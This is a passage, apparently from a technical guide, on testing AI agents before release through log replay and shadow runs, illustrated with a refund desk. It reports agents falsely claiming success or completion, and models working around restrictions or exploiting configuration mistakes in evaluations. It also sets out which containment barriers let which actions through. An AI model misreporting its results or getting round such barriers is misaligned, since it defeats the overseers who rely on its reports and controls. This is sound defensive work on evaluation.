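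Gonuguntla then tested the usual shortcut, which predicts the result of each switch from the new model's own recorded run on the same problem. The predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. The shortcut was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. It missed three real successes and predicted two that never happened. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five. The three missed successes are also among the five changed results above. The two lost solutions are not among the shortcut's errors, because it correctly predicted failure there.

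The actual code changes hardly resembled the predicted ones either, with an average similarity between 0.00 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's recorded change scored only 0.31 or 0.53 against its own control run, so noise limits any prediction from logs even when the model stays the same.

The evidence about actions is much stronger than the evidence about results. Both models were small and solved only 0% to 3% of the problems in their original runs. They were also compressed differently, so differences between them could reflect compression as well as size. More capable agents might take different routes to the same correct repair, which would make their results easier to predict from logs than their actions. Gonuguntla did not test this, and claims only the direction of the five-case result, not its size.

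### Regenerating one response

The best evidence in favor of logs comes from Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of testing with regenerated ChatGPT responses. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series releases. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a method until it fits the results. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

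The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. All 13 cases concern disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Only four of the cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from a retrospective analysis of earlier releases.

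When small changes are included, the simulation predicted correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. In three cases, the prompts drew no extremist responses from any model, and the paper counts such ties as wrong predictions. The simulation still did better, but by less than the headline result suggests.

The simulation did not beat a much simpler prediction, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$). It did better on the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11 cases, but a developer learns which rates those are only after the release. When the simulation predicts little change, the old rate may be just as good a guess.

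OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction across the releases studied was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a prediction with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Recent logs gave better predictions than old ones. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic, compared with 2.44 with public chats from 2023 and 2024. A shop should therefore prefer last month's requests to last year's, especially if its products or policies have changed.

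Recorded conversations also look more natural to a model than tests that people write. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out evaluations, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations.

Tools are harder to replay. For this part of the study, the team used about 120,000 coding runs from OpenAI employees and had a language model simulate the tool results. A second model acted as judge and tried to pick the real ending of a run over the simulated one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

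That is much more realistic, but a realistic result can still be wrong. For example, a simulator might return an order record in the right format with the wrong payment card. Williams and colleagues also note that the original run helps the simulator less when the new model takes a substantially different path. In *The Replay Gap*, the new model took such a path after most early switches.

### Why both results can hold

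Deployment Simulation tests a new response to a real conversation and stops before the response can affect anything. *The Replay Gap* describes a failed shortcut that used one model's complete run to predict how the same model would finish a run that another model had started. Each command in these runs changed what the model saw next.

The two studies also require different levels of accuracy. Deployment Simulation estimates rates over hundreds of thousands of responses, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. That doesn't help a developer testing routing software, who wants to know whether a particular switch would solve a particular problem.

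A refund desk could replay 5,000 recorded cases, stopping each one just before the employee decided on the refund, and count how often the candidate would pay without evidence. This gives a useful estimate of how the candidate decides in situations that employees create. It doesn't show that the candidate would resolve 85% of cases by itself.

A middle way is to combine recorded requests with live tools. *ATLAS* (2026) describes how Meituan, a Chinese company that sells food delivery and other local services, did this before releasing a new version of its assistant. Each candidate worked on 2,000 recorded production requests and called the company's live interfaces, so it could follow its own path within a turn and use current data. The new version scored highest in every group of measures, and a later A/B test with real users supported this result.

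Stored tool results sometimes work nearly as well as live tools. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) tested two models on 100 map tasks, once with live tools and once with stored or simulated results. The scores were broadly similar, though slightly better with replay on several measures. A map search normally doesn't change the map, so the agent's actions are unlikely to make a stored result wrong. A refund does change the order record, so a stored copy may be wrong if the agent reads it afterward.

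### Checking that a replay is faithful

A tester can follow the candidate's own path without using live systems by restoring a copy of those systems as they were when the request arrived, but the log rarely contains everything needed to do this. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) selected 129 tasks from 20,000 recorded sessions with coding agents and rebuilt the files and software that each user had at the start. They repeated the original tool calls in the rebuilt environment and had a model score how closely each result matched the recorded one. Low scores showed where the environment needed repairs. The average score reached 0.92 out of 1, and reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt sets of files. For a refund agent, the equivalent test would be to repeat the employee's lookups in the restored database before running the candidate there.

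The pass rate depends on what the tester compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the saved code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. A rerun passed only if its printed text, database changes and final test result matched the original. With the declared settings, 42 passed, and when they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 passed.

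Most of this gap of 26 came from harmless differences in the text, such as the expiry time of a login. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the gap shrank to 4, and in those four cases the stored data did differ. Ignoring the text is safe when fixed code runs again, but riskier with a live agent, which reads the text and may act on it.

Replays that pass every check can still differ. Liu and Lu compared two replays of the same run that had matching output, databases and test results. Repeated logins had produced 20 different access tokens (the codes that prove a user is logged in) in one replay, but the same token every time in the other. They then logged out of the latest session in both. In the replay with a single token, this also blocked the first session, so a later attempt to add a playlist failed. The attempt succeeded in the other replay. The difference in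 tokens didn't affect the original run, but it may affect a candidate that takes a new path.

Checking that two restored copies agree is also not enough, because both can differ from the original run in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once this was saved too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same throughout, so comparing only final grades would have missed the problem.

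Even if a replay restores the environment exactly, the model's randomness can change the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. In its simulated retailer, agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. After a failed run, the test restores the situation before a chosen step, checks that every earlier tool result is identical byte for byte, and replaces the agent's action at that step. The same agent then continues from there five times. In the placebo, the test repeats the agent's original action instead, and the agent again continues five times. The benefit of the new action is its success rate minus the placebo's.

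The placebo matters because agents often recover on their own. When Canale and Soulis restored 62 failed runs at random steps and repeated the original action, the agents went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a tester would credit those successes to whatever had changed. A placebo can also reveal that a change did harm. In one failed run, a model proposed replacing a refund of 2.66 with one of 12.26. None of the five continuations with the new refund succeeded, compared with three of five with the original. A tester who saw only the failed log and the five new failures would have thought the proposal made no difference, when it had made things worse.

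Canale and Soulis also excluded runs whose results were too unstable under replay, which left 103 of 143. This makes comparisons clearer, but a team that does the same also removes the cases where the agent's result depends most on luck.

A shop that compares two agent versions should therefore restore each case and let both versions continue from it several times. If the candidate succeeds in 60% of the restored cases and the incumbent succeeded in 50% of them in the log, the incumbent might also reach 60% on a second attempt. When the candidate is compared with an employee, she can't repeat the case as a control because she would remember it. The shop can still run the candidate twice to measure how much its success rate varies, and treat differences of that size as noise.

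### What replay does better

A live case never recurs in exactly the same form. The order changes, the refund period ends, and a payment service that timed out yesterday works today. A recording lets a developer test a fix on the exact case that went wrong. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turned six recorded incidents into tests that run after every code change. In one incident, an agent took the refund amount from the order's ID number, and the fix was to cap refunds.

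To test the repair, Chawla and Koul take the model's mistaken refund request from the recording and run the new refund tool on it. The test passes if the cap blocks the payment. Reusing the tool's recorded result would make the test useless, because the recorded refund succeeds whether or not the new tool has a cap. A tool that pays out real money should run in a sandbox during this test.

All six tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests with a live tool caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that took every result from the recording caught none. Another 110 changes did not affect how the tools handled the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. A single recorded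 refund tests only one amount, so a shop would need more cases on both sides of the cap. The incidents were also simple, and Chawla and Koul built them themselves, using stand-ins for the model.

Replay can cost almost nothing. When every result came from the recording, the six incidents ran in 3.5 milliseconds without calling a model, and 20 repetitions gave identical results. Testing a new model costs more because the model has to produce its own responses, but the shop can test it on 500 informative cases instead of paying for a second agent on all 10,000 requests a day.

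This choice matters most for rare cases. A random sample is unlikely to contain them, and OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A situation that arises in one of every million refund requests would reach the shop about once every 100 days, so a two-week shadow test would probably miss it. But if the shop has recorded the situation once, it can replay it for every later candidate on the first day of testing.

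None of this requires exposing customers to the candidate. Recordings can contain names, addresses and passwords, so Chawla and Koul remove sensitive values before saving the recordings. The test can catch a candidate that would use the order number as the refund amount, instead of the price, before it has access to live orders.

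## Real latency, errors, data freshness and authorization

Live reads expose the candidate to response delays, occasional errors, data that changes during the run, and rules about who may see or do what. Recordings mostly leave out these conditions, which can change an agent's next step. The shadow test also distorts these conditions, because the candidate's writes never happen and the incumbent is working on the same cases.

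### Latency

An agent waits for each tool result before it chooses its next step, so slow tools use up time it could have spent on more steps. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time of a run with $N$ steps as

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i + d_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the time the model takes to write step $i$ and $d_i$ is the time the tool takes to answer.

In one experiment, six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, played four text adventure games against the clock. Tool calls were instant or took about 2, 10 or 50 seconds. With instant tools and a budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat both larger models in one game because it was fast enough to make more moves. The largest model had no clear advantage in the other three games. With 50-second delays, models of different sizes made about the same number of moves, and the largest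 model scored best in all four games. A shop choosing between a small, fast candidate and a large, slow one could therefore pick the wrong one if its test tools respond instantly.

Most deployed agents don't have to respond immediately. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the limit on response time was most often on the order of minutes, 17% of agents had no defined limit, and only 5 of the 20 agents studied in detail had to respond in real time. Some tasks allow far less time. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) tests agents that must press a key before a prompt disappears, 250 to 2,000 milliseconds after it appears. The median reaction took 567 to 730 milliseconds, so an agent could choose the right key but press it too late.

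Average times hide tail delay, the delay of the slowest few percent of calls or runs. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), half of 834 simulated customer-service conversations finished within 116 seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than 469 seconds. Runs with many calls are more likely to include a slow one. If 5% of calls take longer than 3 seconds, a run with ten calls has a 40% chance of including at least one ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

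A shadow run captures the real delays of live reads, provided the interceptor logs when each call starts and ends. The log also needs to show when the candidate started work, or time in the queue will look like slowness in the candidate.

Simulated writes make a run look too fast, because the interceptor can answer within milliseconds. Suppose the candidate makes five model calls of 2 seconds each and two lookups of 1 second each. A real refund would add 6 seconds and a real email 2 seconds. The run would take 12 seconds in the shadow test but 20 in production, so it would meet a 15-second limit in the test and miss it in production. To fix this, the interceptor can delay each simulated result by the time a real write of the same type took, picked at random from the incumbent's log. Using the average time instead would leave out the unusually slow writes.

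### Errors

When a tool fails, an agent often carries on and produces a worse answer. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, using agents that rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They placed a program between the agent and its tools that could delay a result by 30 seconds, never return it, replace it with an error message or alter it. They ran 25 tasks with two models and three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs, a third of them with faults.

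The faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. More than 90% of the runs with faults still finished, so a tester who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than the one with 20 billion.

The size of the drop depends on which faults a tester injects. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on problem reports from 1,774 public software projects, and 91% of their faults recur on every call until someone repairs the tool. People are more likely to report a lasting fault than one that disappears after a second, so the researchers call their mix a stress test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) focuses on temporary faults instead, including 30% timeouts, 25% server errors and 20% rate limits.

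With live reads, the mix of responses comes from the real services. If one read in 1,000 fails, a full shadow test of 10,000 cases a day with two reads each will include about 20 failed reads a day, enough to show how the candidate handles a failed lookup. But the refund and the email never reach their services, so they never fail unless the tester injects faults, the most important of which is a timeout.

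### A refund that times out

Suppose the candidate requests a $45 refund for the broken kettle, which was part of a $120 order, and its program stops waiting after 30 seconds. The payment provider may never have received the request, it may have paid the refund but its reply got lost, or it may still be processing the request and pay a minute later. The candidate receives the same timeout in all three cases.

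If the agent requests the refund again and the original request also goes through, the customer receives $90. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid would not prevent this, because $90 is less than $120.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three mistakes an agent can make when it doesn't know whether an action worked: repeating it, assuming it worked, or trying to undo it. At the refund desk, trying to undo a refund that never arrived could mean charging the customer again. Databases that work together run a recovery procedure to determine the outcome, but an outside service runs no such procedure with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown unless the service offers a way to check it.

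An idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's program attaches to a write, makes it safe to repeat the request. If the provider receives the same key again, it returns the result of the original request instead of paying twice. Providers keep keys for a limited time, 24 hours by default in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026). The table applies the analysis in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) to the refund.

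| After the timeout, the agent | Request never ran | Request still in progress | Refund paid but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the same key | 1 refund | 1 refund | 1 refund |
| Retries with a new key or none | 1 refund | 2 refunds | 2 refunds |
| Does not retry | No refund | 1 refund | 1 refund |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models as agents in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing and email. Li injected 12 kinds of fault and counted every action that took effect. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the write was still in progress, the check found nothing, and they duplicated it in 56% of runs.

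In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Each task told the agent to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates of writes still in progress rose from 58% to 71% across six models of varying strength.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. If the original request never ran, the agent eventually has to resend it to finish the task. But if the original request is still in progress at that point, every check has given the same result as if it had never run, so the agent resends it and the customer gets two refunds.

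Waiting before the check works only if the longest possible delay is known. When every delayed write took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of runs, but 60 seconds did so in only 43%. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting an hour still failed in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

Keys worked much better. When Li made them available for every write, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of writes that were still in progress, and none of those retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the original request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

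Wording can affect which key an agent uses. Liu and colleagues showed three GPT-5.6 models a valid key and an invalid one. One model, Luna, retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". The other two models chose correctly every time.

It is safer for the program around the agent to create the key once, save it and attach it to every retry than to recalculate it each time. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key depends on the agent, the action, its details and a block of time. If each block were a clock hour, a request at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 would get different keys.

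The service also has to save the key and the action together. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that saved an agent's request first and completed the key in a separate step. According to the system's code, if the confirmation of the first step got lost, a retry would record the request a second time.

Automatic retries in the software around the agent can make matters worse. When Li added a layer that silently repeated failed requests, as many standard software libraries do, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. The retries had already produced duplicate effects before any sign of a problem reached the model.

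An agent can also avoid duplicating an action without knowing whether the action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded agent actions and interrupted the reply after each action had taken effect. Simple setups repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while a setup with keys and a log of actions repeated none. When Xu kept the keys and the log but removed the step that checks the other system to see what happened, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in every completed trial. A refund agent without that check can't truthfully tell the customer whether the money is coming.

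Simulated refunds in a shadow test never reach the provider, so they can't produce a real timeout. The interceptor can return a timeout for some of them instead. For each one, it should choose a hidden outcome (never ran, paid or still in progress) and make later lookups match. The tester can then check whether the candidate retries with the same key and what it tells the customer in the meantime.

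### Rate limits shared with the incumbent

The candidate's live reads also use capacity that the incumbent needs. Suppose the order database accepts 100 calls a second and the incumbent uses 60. The candidate makes 1.5 times as many calls per case, so shadowing every case would add 90 calls a second. Only 40 a second are free, so the shop can shadow at most 40/90, or 44%, of its traffic. If it keeps 20 calls a second in reserve for peaks, it can shadow only 20/90, or 22%.

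If the shop shadowed everything anyway, the two agents would send 150 calls a second and the database would reject 50 of them. If the rejections were spread evenly, a third of the incumbent's calls would fail, which would affect real customers. Google warns that a new version can harm the version it is being compared with when both depend on the same system. That harm also makes the comparison unreliable.

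Agents can also react to refusals by making more calls. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that agents made an average of 1.2 to 1.8 extra tool calls after a fault, depending on their design. Rate limits did the most harm of the fault types tested separately, but the success rate with them was only 2.5 percentage points lower than with a mix of faults. The tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the ranking of fault types may not hold for current agents.

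A small shadow sample protects the incumbent but hides how many calls the candidate would make at full traffic. At 22% of traffic, the candidate makes about 20 calls a second and never reaches the limit. If it took over all the work, it would average 90 calls a second. During an hour with 50% more traffic, it would make 135 a second, which is well over the limit. A tester has to calculate these full-traffic rates from the number of calls per case.

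In that busy hour, the incumbent alone would use 90 calls a second. Even without a reserve, the shop could then shadow only 10/135, or 7%, of its traffic. The shadow share should therefore adjust to the current load, and the system should drop shadow cases before it delays real ones. It should drop whole cases rather than individual calls, because a run that loses a few calls will look as if the candidate failed.

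Skipping cases at busy times leaves a sample mostly from quiet hours. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. A shop that shadows 22% of its traffic on average may have almost no evidence from the hour when the candidate is most likely to fail, so it should report the share of traffic shadowed in each hour.

### Data freshness

Outdated data is harder for an agent to handle than an error message. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) gave five agent setups identical recorded tool results, then changed one result in each test. On average, the agents passed 8.6 of 10 tests with a timeout but only 5 of 10 with outdated data. In a test where the task was to find India's current population, three of the five agents reported a 2011 census figure as current, although the tool result included the year.

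Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. They didn't help with outdated data, where its score went from 4 to 3, because an outdated result looks like a success and doesn't trigger a retry.

Agents can also rely on old lookups for too long. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes agents that ignore the time between messages, so they trust old results or repeat lookups for facts that are unlikely to have changed. In *STT-Arena* (2026), where the situation changes during the task, one of the main failures was continuing with an outdated plan.

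Even a new lookup can return old data if a service takes time to show recent changes. Li looked at runs in which a write succeeded but its reply was lost, and the agent checked before retrying. The agent still duplicated the write 13.4% of the time when the lookup could lag, compared with 0.8% when it was always current. In a separate comparison, removing notes about the lag from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%.

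Live reads expose the shadow test to real lag, but also to the incumbent's changes, which is how the free-running candidate found a refund it had not made. Suppose the customer writes at 10:00:00, the incumbent refunds $45 at 10:00:50, and the candidate, running late, looks up the order at 10:01:30. The candidate correctly decides not to pay again, but a scoring program that checks for a $45 refund marks it wrong.

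Contamination can also make the candidate look better than it is. Suppose the employee has added a note saying that the photo is fine and the refund is approved. A candidate that would have paid without asking for a photo can now see the employee's decision, and its refund counts as correct. The shop can measure the problem by counting the runs in which the candidate read a record after the incumbent changed it.

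There are three common-sense ways to reduce contamination:

| Method | Can the incumbent's changes get in? | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Start both at the same moment | Yes, if the candidate is slower | Control over when the extra load arrives |
| Read data as of the time the request arrived | No | Real changes and lag during the run |
| Reuse what the incumbent read before its first write | No | Answers to lookups the incumbent never made |

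Starting both agents together keeps the data live, but they rarely work at the same speed. A candidate with long-tail latency, like the one in *Reinforced Agent*, will often still be reading after the incumbent has paid. It may also rely on a change that the shop later withdraws, such as a refund that staff cancel after ten minutes. Trofimov and Novikov compare such cases to a "dirty read", in which one program reads a change that another program makes and later cancels.

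Reading data as of a timestamp works only where a system keeps old versions of its records. The shop can set up its own order database to keep them, but an outside payment provider may return only the current state. The method also hides later changes that the candidate should notice. If the customer withdraws the complaint at 10:01, for example, the candidate will still refund the customer.

Reusing the incumbent's reads adds no load, but the candidate may make a call that the incumbent didn't. AgentCheck returns the recorded result when a tool call matches one in the recording, and switches to the live tools once the agent takes a different path. At the refund desk, the candidate could then see an order record from 10:00:00 that shows no refund and a payment record from 10:01:30 that shows one. The records disagree only because the test mixes recorded and live data, but a careful candidate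 might stop and ask a person to investigate.

For most refund cases, the shop should give the candidate the shop's order records as they stood when the case arrived, and the payment provider data that the incumbent read. This doesn't test how the candidate handles lag or changing records, so the shop should also run a smaller group of cases through both agents at the same time with live reads, and exclude contaminated cases from the score.

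### Authorization

An agent with access to real systems will sometimes be denied permission. It should report the denial without inventing a result or looking for a way around the rule. In Mazumder and Lia's study, the five agents passed an average of 8.8 of 10 tests that included a denial, but the weakest passed only 5. When denied permission to write a file, the strongest agent investigated for several steps and then reported that it lacked permission, whereas a weaker agent claimed success.

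The instructions an agent receives also affect what happens after a refusal. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system with several settings. In one, the agent asks the user for access. In another, called "YOLO", a language model grants the missing permissions automatically and the agent tries again. *AC4A* calls this setting insecure. A shadow run has no user to ask, so a candidate that correctly requests access cannot continue. The tester should count this as a correct stop, not an unfinished case.

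Whether a system refuses a request depends on whose identity the agent uses. An agent with a delegated identity holds an access token issued on behalf of a particular customer or employee, so other systems apply that person's permissions. A service account gives the agent its own identity, often with the same broad permissions in every case.

Suppose the candidate gets one digit of the order number wrong and looks up another customer's order. The database denies the request if the candidate is using the delegated identity of the customer it is serving, but a service account that can read every order lets the lookup succeed, and the candidate continues with the wrong order. If production uses delegated identity, the shadow test should use it too. Otherwise, the test will hide both the denial and how the candidate responds to it.

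If the candidate uses a copy of the customer's token, access logs will attribute the candidate's lookups to the customer, along with any write that gets past the interceptor. A separate read-only token for the same person, labeled as part of the test, avoids this.

Tokens also expire. If a token lasts five minutes, a candidate as slow as the one in *Reinforced Agent* would outlast it in more than 5% of runs. A copied request that waits six minutes in the queue would arrive with an expired token, and every lookup would fail through no fault of the candidate. The shop should issue a new token when the candidate starts and let it expire normally. A service account with long-lasting credentials would not test how the candidate handles expiry in the middle of a case.

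Permission can also depend on earlier actions. Suppose the shop allows $100 in refunds per customer per day, and the candidate simulates $60 refunds for two of a customer's orders on the same day. The permission server records neither, so both seem acceptable, although it would refuse the second in production. The incumbent can cause the opposite error. If it has already refunded $60, the server may refuse the candidate's identical refund because only $40 is left.

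The system has to check permission before each action and block the action if permission is missing. Xu gave agents' actions invalid or outdated permissions. A setup that executed the actions anyway carried out all 100 unauthorized actions, while one that refused them carried out none and was not measurably slower. This result nearly follows from the design, but it shows that agents can't be relied on to notice outdated permissions. A shadow test can't show that unauthorized actions would be blocked if its interceptor reports success for every simulated refund without checking permission.

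If the shop gives the candidate read-only credentials, it cannot test whether production would permit a refund. If the refund request reaches the payment provider, the provider will refuse it even if the rules allow it. If the interceptor stops the request and reports success, the candidate may seem able to make refunds that the permission server would block.

If the candidate has full credentials, the shop can test it with the permissions it would have in production, but only the interceptor prevents real payments. If the interceptor lets through one refund request in 10,000, a shadow test with 10,000 refund requests a day would pay about one customer a day by mistake, often on top of the incumbent's refund.

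Read-only credentials are the better default for a refund desk, unless the provider offers a dry-run interface that checks a refund without paying it. A refund may then unexpectedly be refused in production, but an employee can sort that out. If the test uses full credentials instead, a faulty interceptor can let through payments that the shop may never recover.

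## Keeping side effects read-only or simulated

The interceptor is supposed to let the candidate's reads through and block its writes. This is easy when the read is an order lookup and the write is a refund. However, some reads also have side effects, and the shop has to decide how to handle them before the test begins.

### What counts as read-only

Most tool calls to outside services use HTTP, the protocol behind web pages, in which every request has a method such as GET, POST or DELETE. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe by this definition, but POST and DELETE are not.

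The definition concerns what the client asks for, but the server may do more. According to an older version of the standard, reprinted in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, it is "not possible to ensure" that a GET request has no side effects, but users aren't accountable for side effects they did not request. Rose (2017) suggested on a standards mailing list that the judgment is left to the client because the client cannot know what the server is actually doing.

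That division of responsibility is reasonable for a browser and a website, but a shop running a shadow test needs a stricter rule because it deliberately sends extra requests about real customers.

Suppose the candidate has a tool that fetches the customer's latest email. In IMAP, a common protocol for reading mail, fetching a message normally marks it as seen. If the candidate fetches the email before the employee reads it, the employee's inbox no longer shows it as new, and the customer may wait days for an answer. The shop can fix this by changing the tool to use another form of the fetch command, which doesn't mark the message as seen.

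A paid lookup costs money even if it changes nothing in the shop's records. If a fraud check costs two cents and the candidate makes one per case, shadowing 10,000 cases a day adds $200 a day. The fraud service may also count the checks on each card, so the extra check could make an honest customer look suspicious.

If the candidate searches the web for a customer's name and address, nothing in the shop's systems changes, but another company now has the data and the shop can't take it back. Many systems also write an audit record whenever someone opens a customer's file. This does change the shop's systems, but the shop should keep the record because the candidate really did read the file. The record only needs a label marking it as part of a test, so that the extra views don't set off an alarm.

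A practical rule is to allow a read if it leaves nobody outside the test worse off. The order lookup passes, and so does the email fetch if it doesn't change the mailbox. For the fraud check, the interceptor can reuse the result the incumbent already paid for. The web search should stay blocked unless the interceptor can remove the customer's details first.

The shop can't get the same result by allowing GET requests and blocking everything else. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) lists POST as only potentially unsafe, because many services also use it for searches that are too long to fit in a web address. Filtering by method would block those searches but allow a GET request that marks an email as seen. The new QUERY method provides a safe way to send long searches, and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as a standard, RFC 10008. Until services adopt it, the interceptor needs a rule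 for each tool.

### Why a read-only label is not a safeguard

In the Model Context Protocol, a developer can add a read-only hint to a tool's description. A tool without the hint is treated as one that may write. The protocol doesn't enforce the hint, so a tool that has it could still pay a refund. According to the specification, developers should not trust these hints unless they trust the server that supplies them.

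A read-only label can also become wrong when the tool changes. Suppose a developer labels a tool read-only because it only looks up the status of a refund. A later version also resends any refund that has been pending for more than an hour. If nobody changes the label, every lookup of one of those refunds risks a second payment.

Some tools can't be labeled simply as read-only or write. A tool that runs database commands may read an order with one command and delete it with the next, so the interceptor has to examine each command. It can still misclassify one, because a command that begins as a lookup can call a stored function that changes records.

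The hint can still help the shop draw up its own list of approved tools. The shop can block every tool without the hint and have an employee review the others. Each approval should apply to one version of a tool, so that an employee reviews the tool again after each update. Unknown tools should start out blocked, because wrongly allowing a refund loses the shop money, while wrongly blocking a read only makes the test somewhat less realistic.

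### Where to enforce the rule

The candidate's prompt is the worst place to put the rule, although it is the easiest. A candidate that obeys an instruction not to make real refunds never attempts one, which leaves the tester with nothing to examine, and a candidate that disobeys may pay the customer twice.

Models sometimes act against the intentions of the people testing them, as the false police tip showed. Anthropic's October 2026 report on such unintended actions covers its internal use of Claude as well as its evaluations, and includes cases in which the model worked around restrictions. Anthropic considers this behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year, but at a refund desk, one unintended form submission could issue a payment.

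A more capable candidate is not necessarily safer. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, tested six models on office tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. When all six ran on the same agent software, the top five completed 53% to 63% of the ordinary tasks. Their rates of unsafe actions, such as leaking confidential data, ranged from 7% to 23%, and the models that completed more tasks were not consistently safer.

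The interceptor is a better place for the rule because it can examine each call before the tool runs and return a believable result so the run can continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related safeguard, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For known writes such as refunds, a fixed rule is more dependable because a classifier can miss some of them.

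However, the interceptor only handles calls that pass through it. A candidate that can run its own code might contact the payment provider directly. If the candidate has a read-only credential, the provider will reject the refund however the request arrives. But then the shop can't test whether the refund would have been allowed in production.

The shop can also restrict the network so that the candidate's environment can reach only approved addresses. This blocks routes that nobody thought of. But if lookups and refunds go to the same address over an encrypted connection, a simple network rule can't block refunds while allowing lookups. The most drastic version is to cut off the internet completely, as Anthropic did for its internal evaluations.

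The shop can give the candidate an account that can't write to the order database, or connect it to a read-only copy. In a PostgreSQL database, making sessions read-only by default isn't enough, because the candidate can switch that setting off in its own session. Database permissions also don't prevent refunds through an outside payment provider.

| Place | What it can stop | What gets past it |
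|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing reliably | Any call the model decides to make |
| Interceptor | Known writes, one call at a time | Calls that take another route, hidden effects inside a tool |
| Credential | Writes to one service by any route | Side effects of permitted reads |
| Network | Connections to unapproved addresses | Writes to approved addresses |
| Database | Changes to that database | Payments, emails and other outside effects |

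Every barrier except the prompt works even when the model makes a bad decision, and using several helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an interceptor would let through one mistaken refund a day, but the credential behind it wrongly permits only one refund in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the shop makes one mistaken refund every 1,000 days on average. But if a developer adds a store-credit tool with its own full credential and forgets to register it with the interceptor, neither barrier stops the tool from issuing credit by mistake.

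The barriers need testing too. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations and found that models had used configuration mistakes, though none of these led to outside systems being compromised. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tools to reach outside resources. Before each shadow test, a shop can run a short script from the candidate's environment that tries to refund a test order, email the shop's own address and open an unapproved website. If any attempt succeeds, the test shouldn't start.

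### Stopping the run or asking for a dry run

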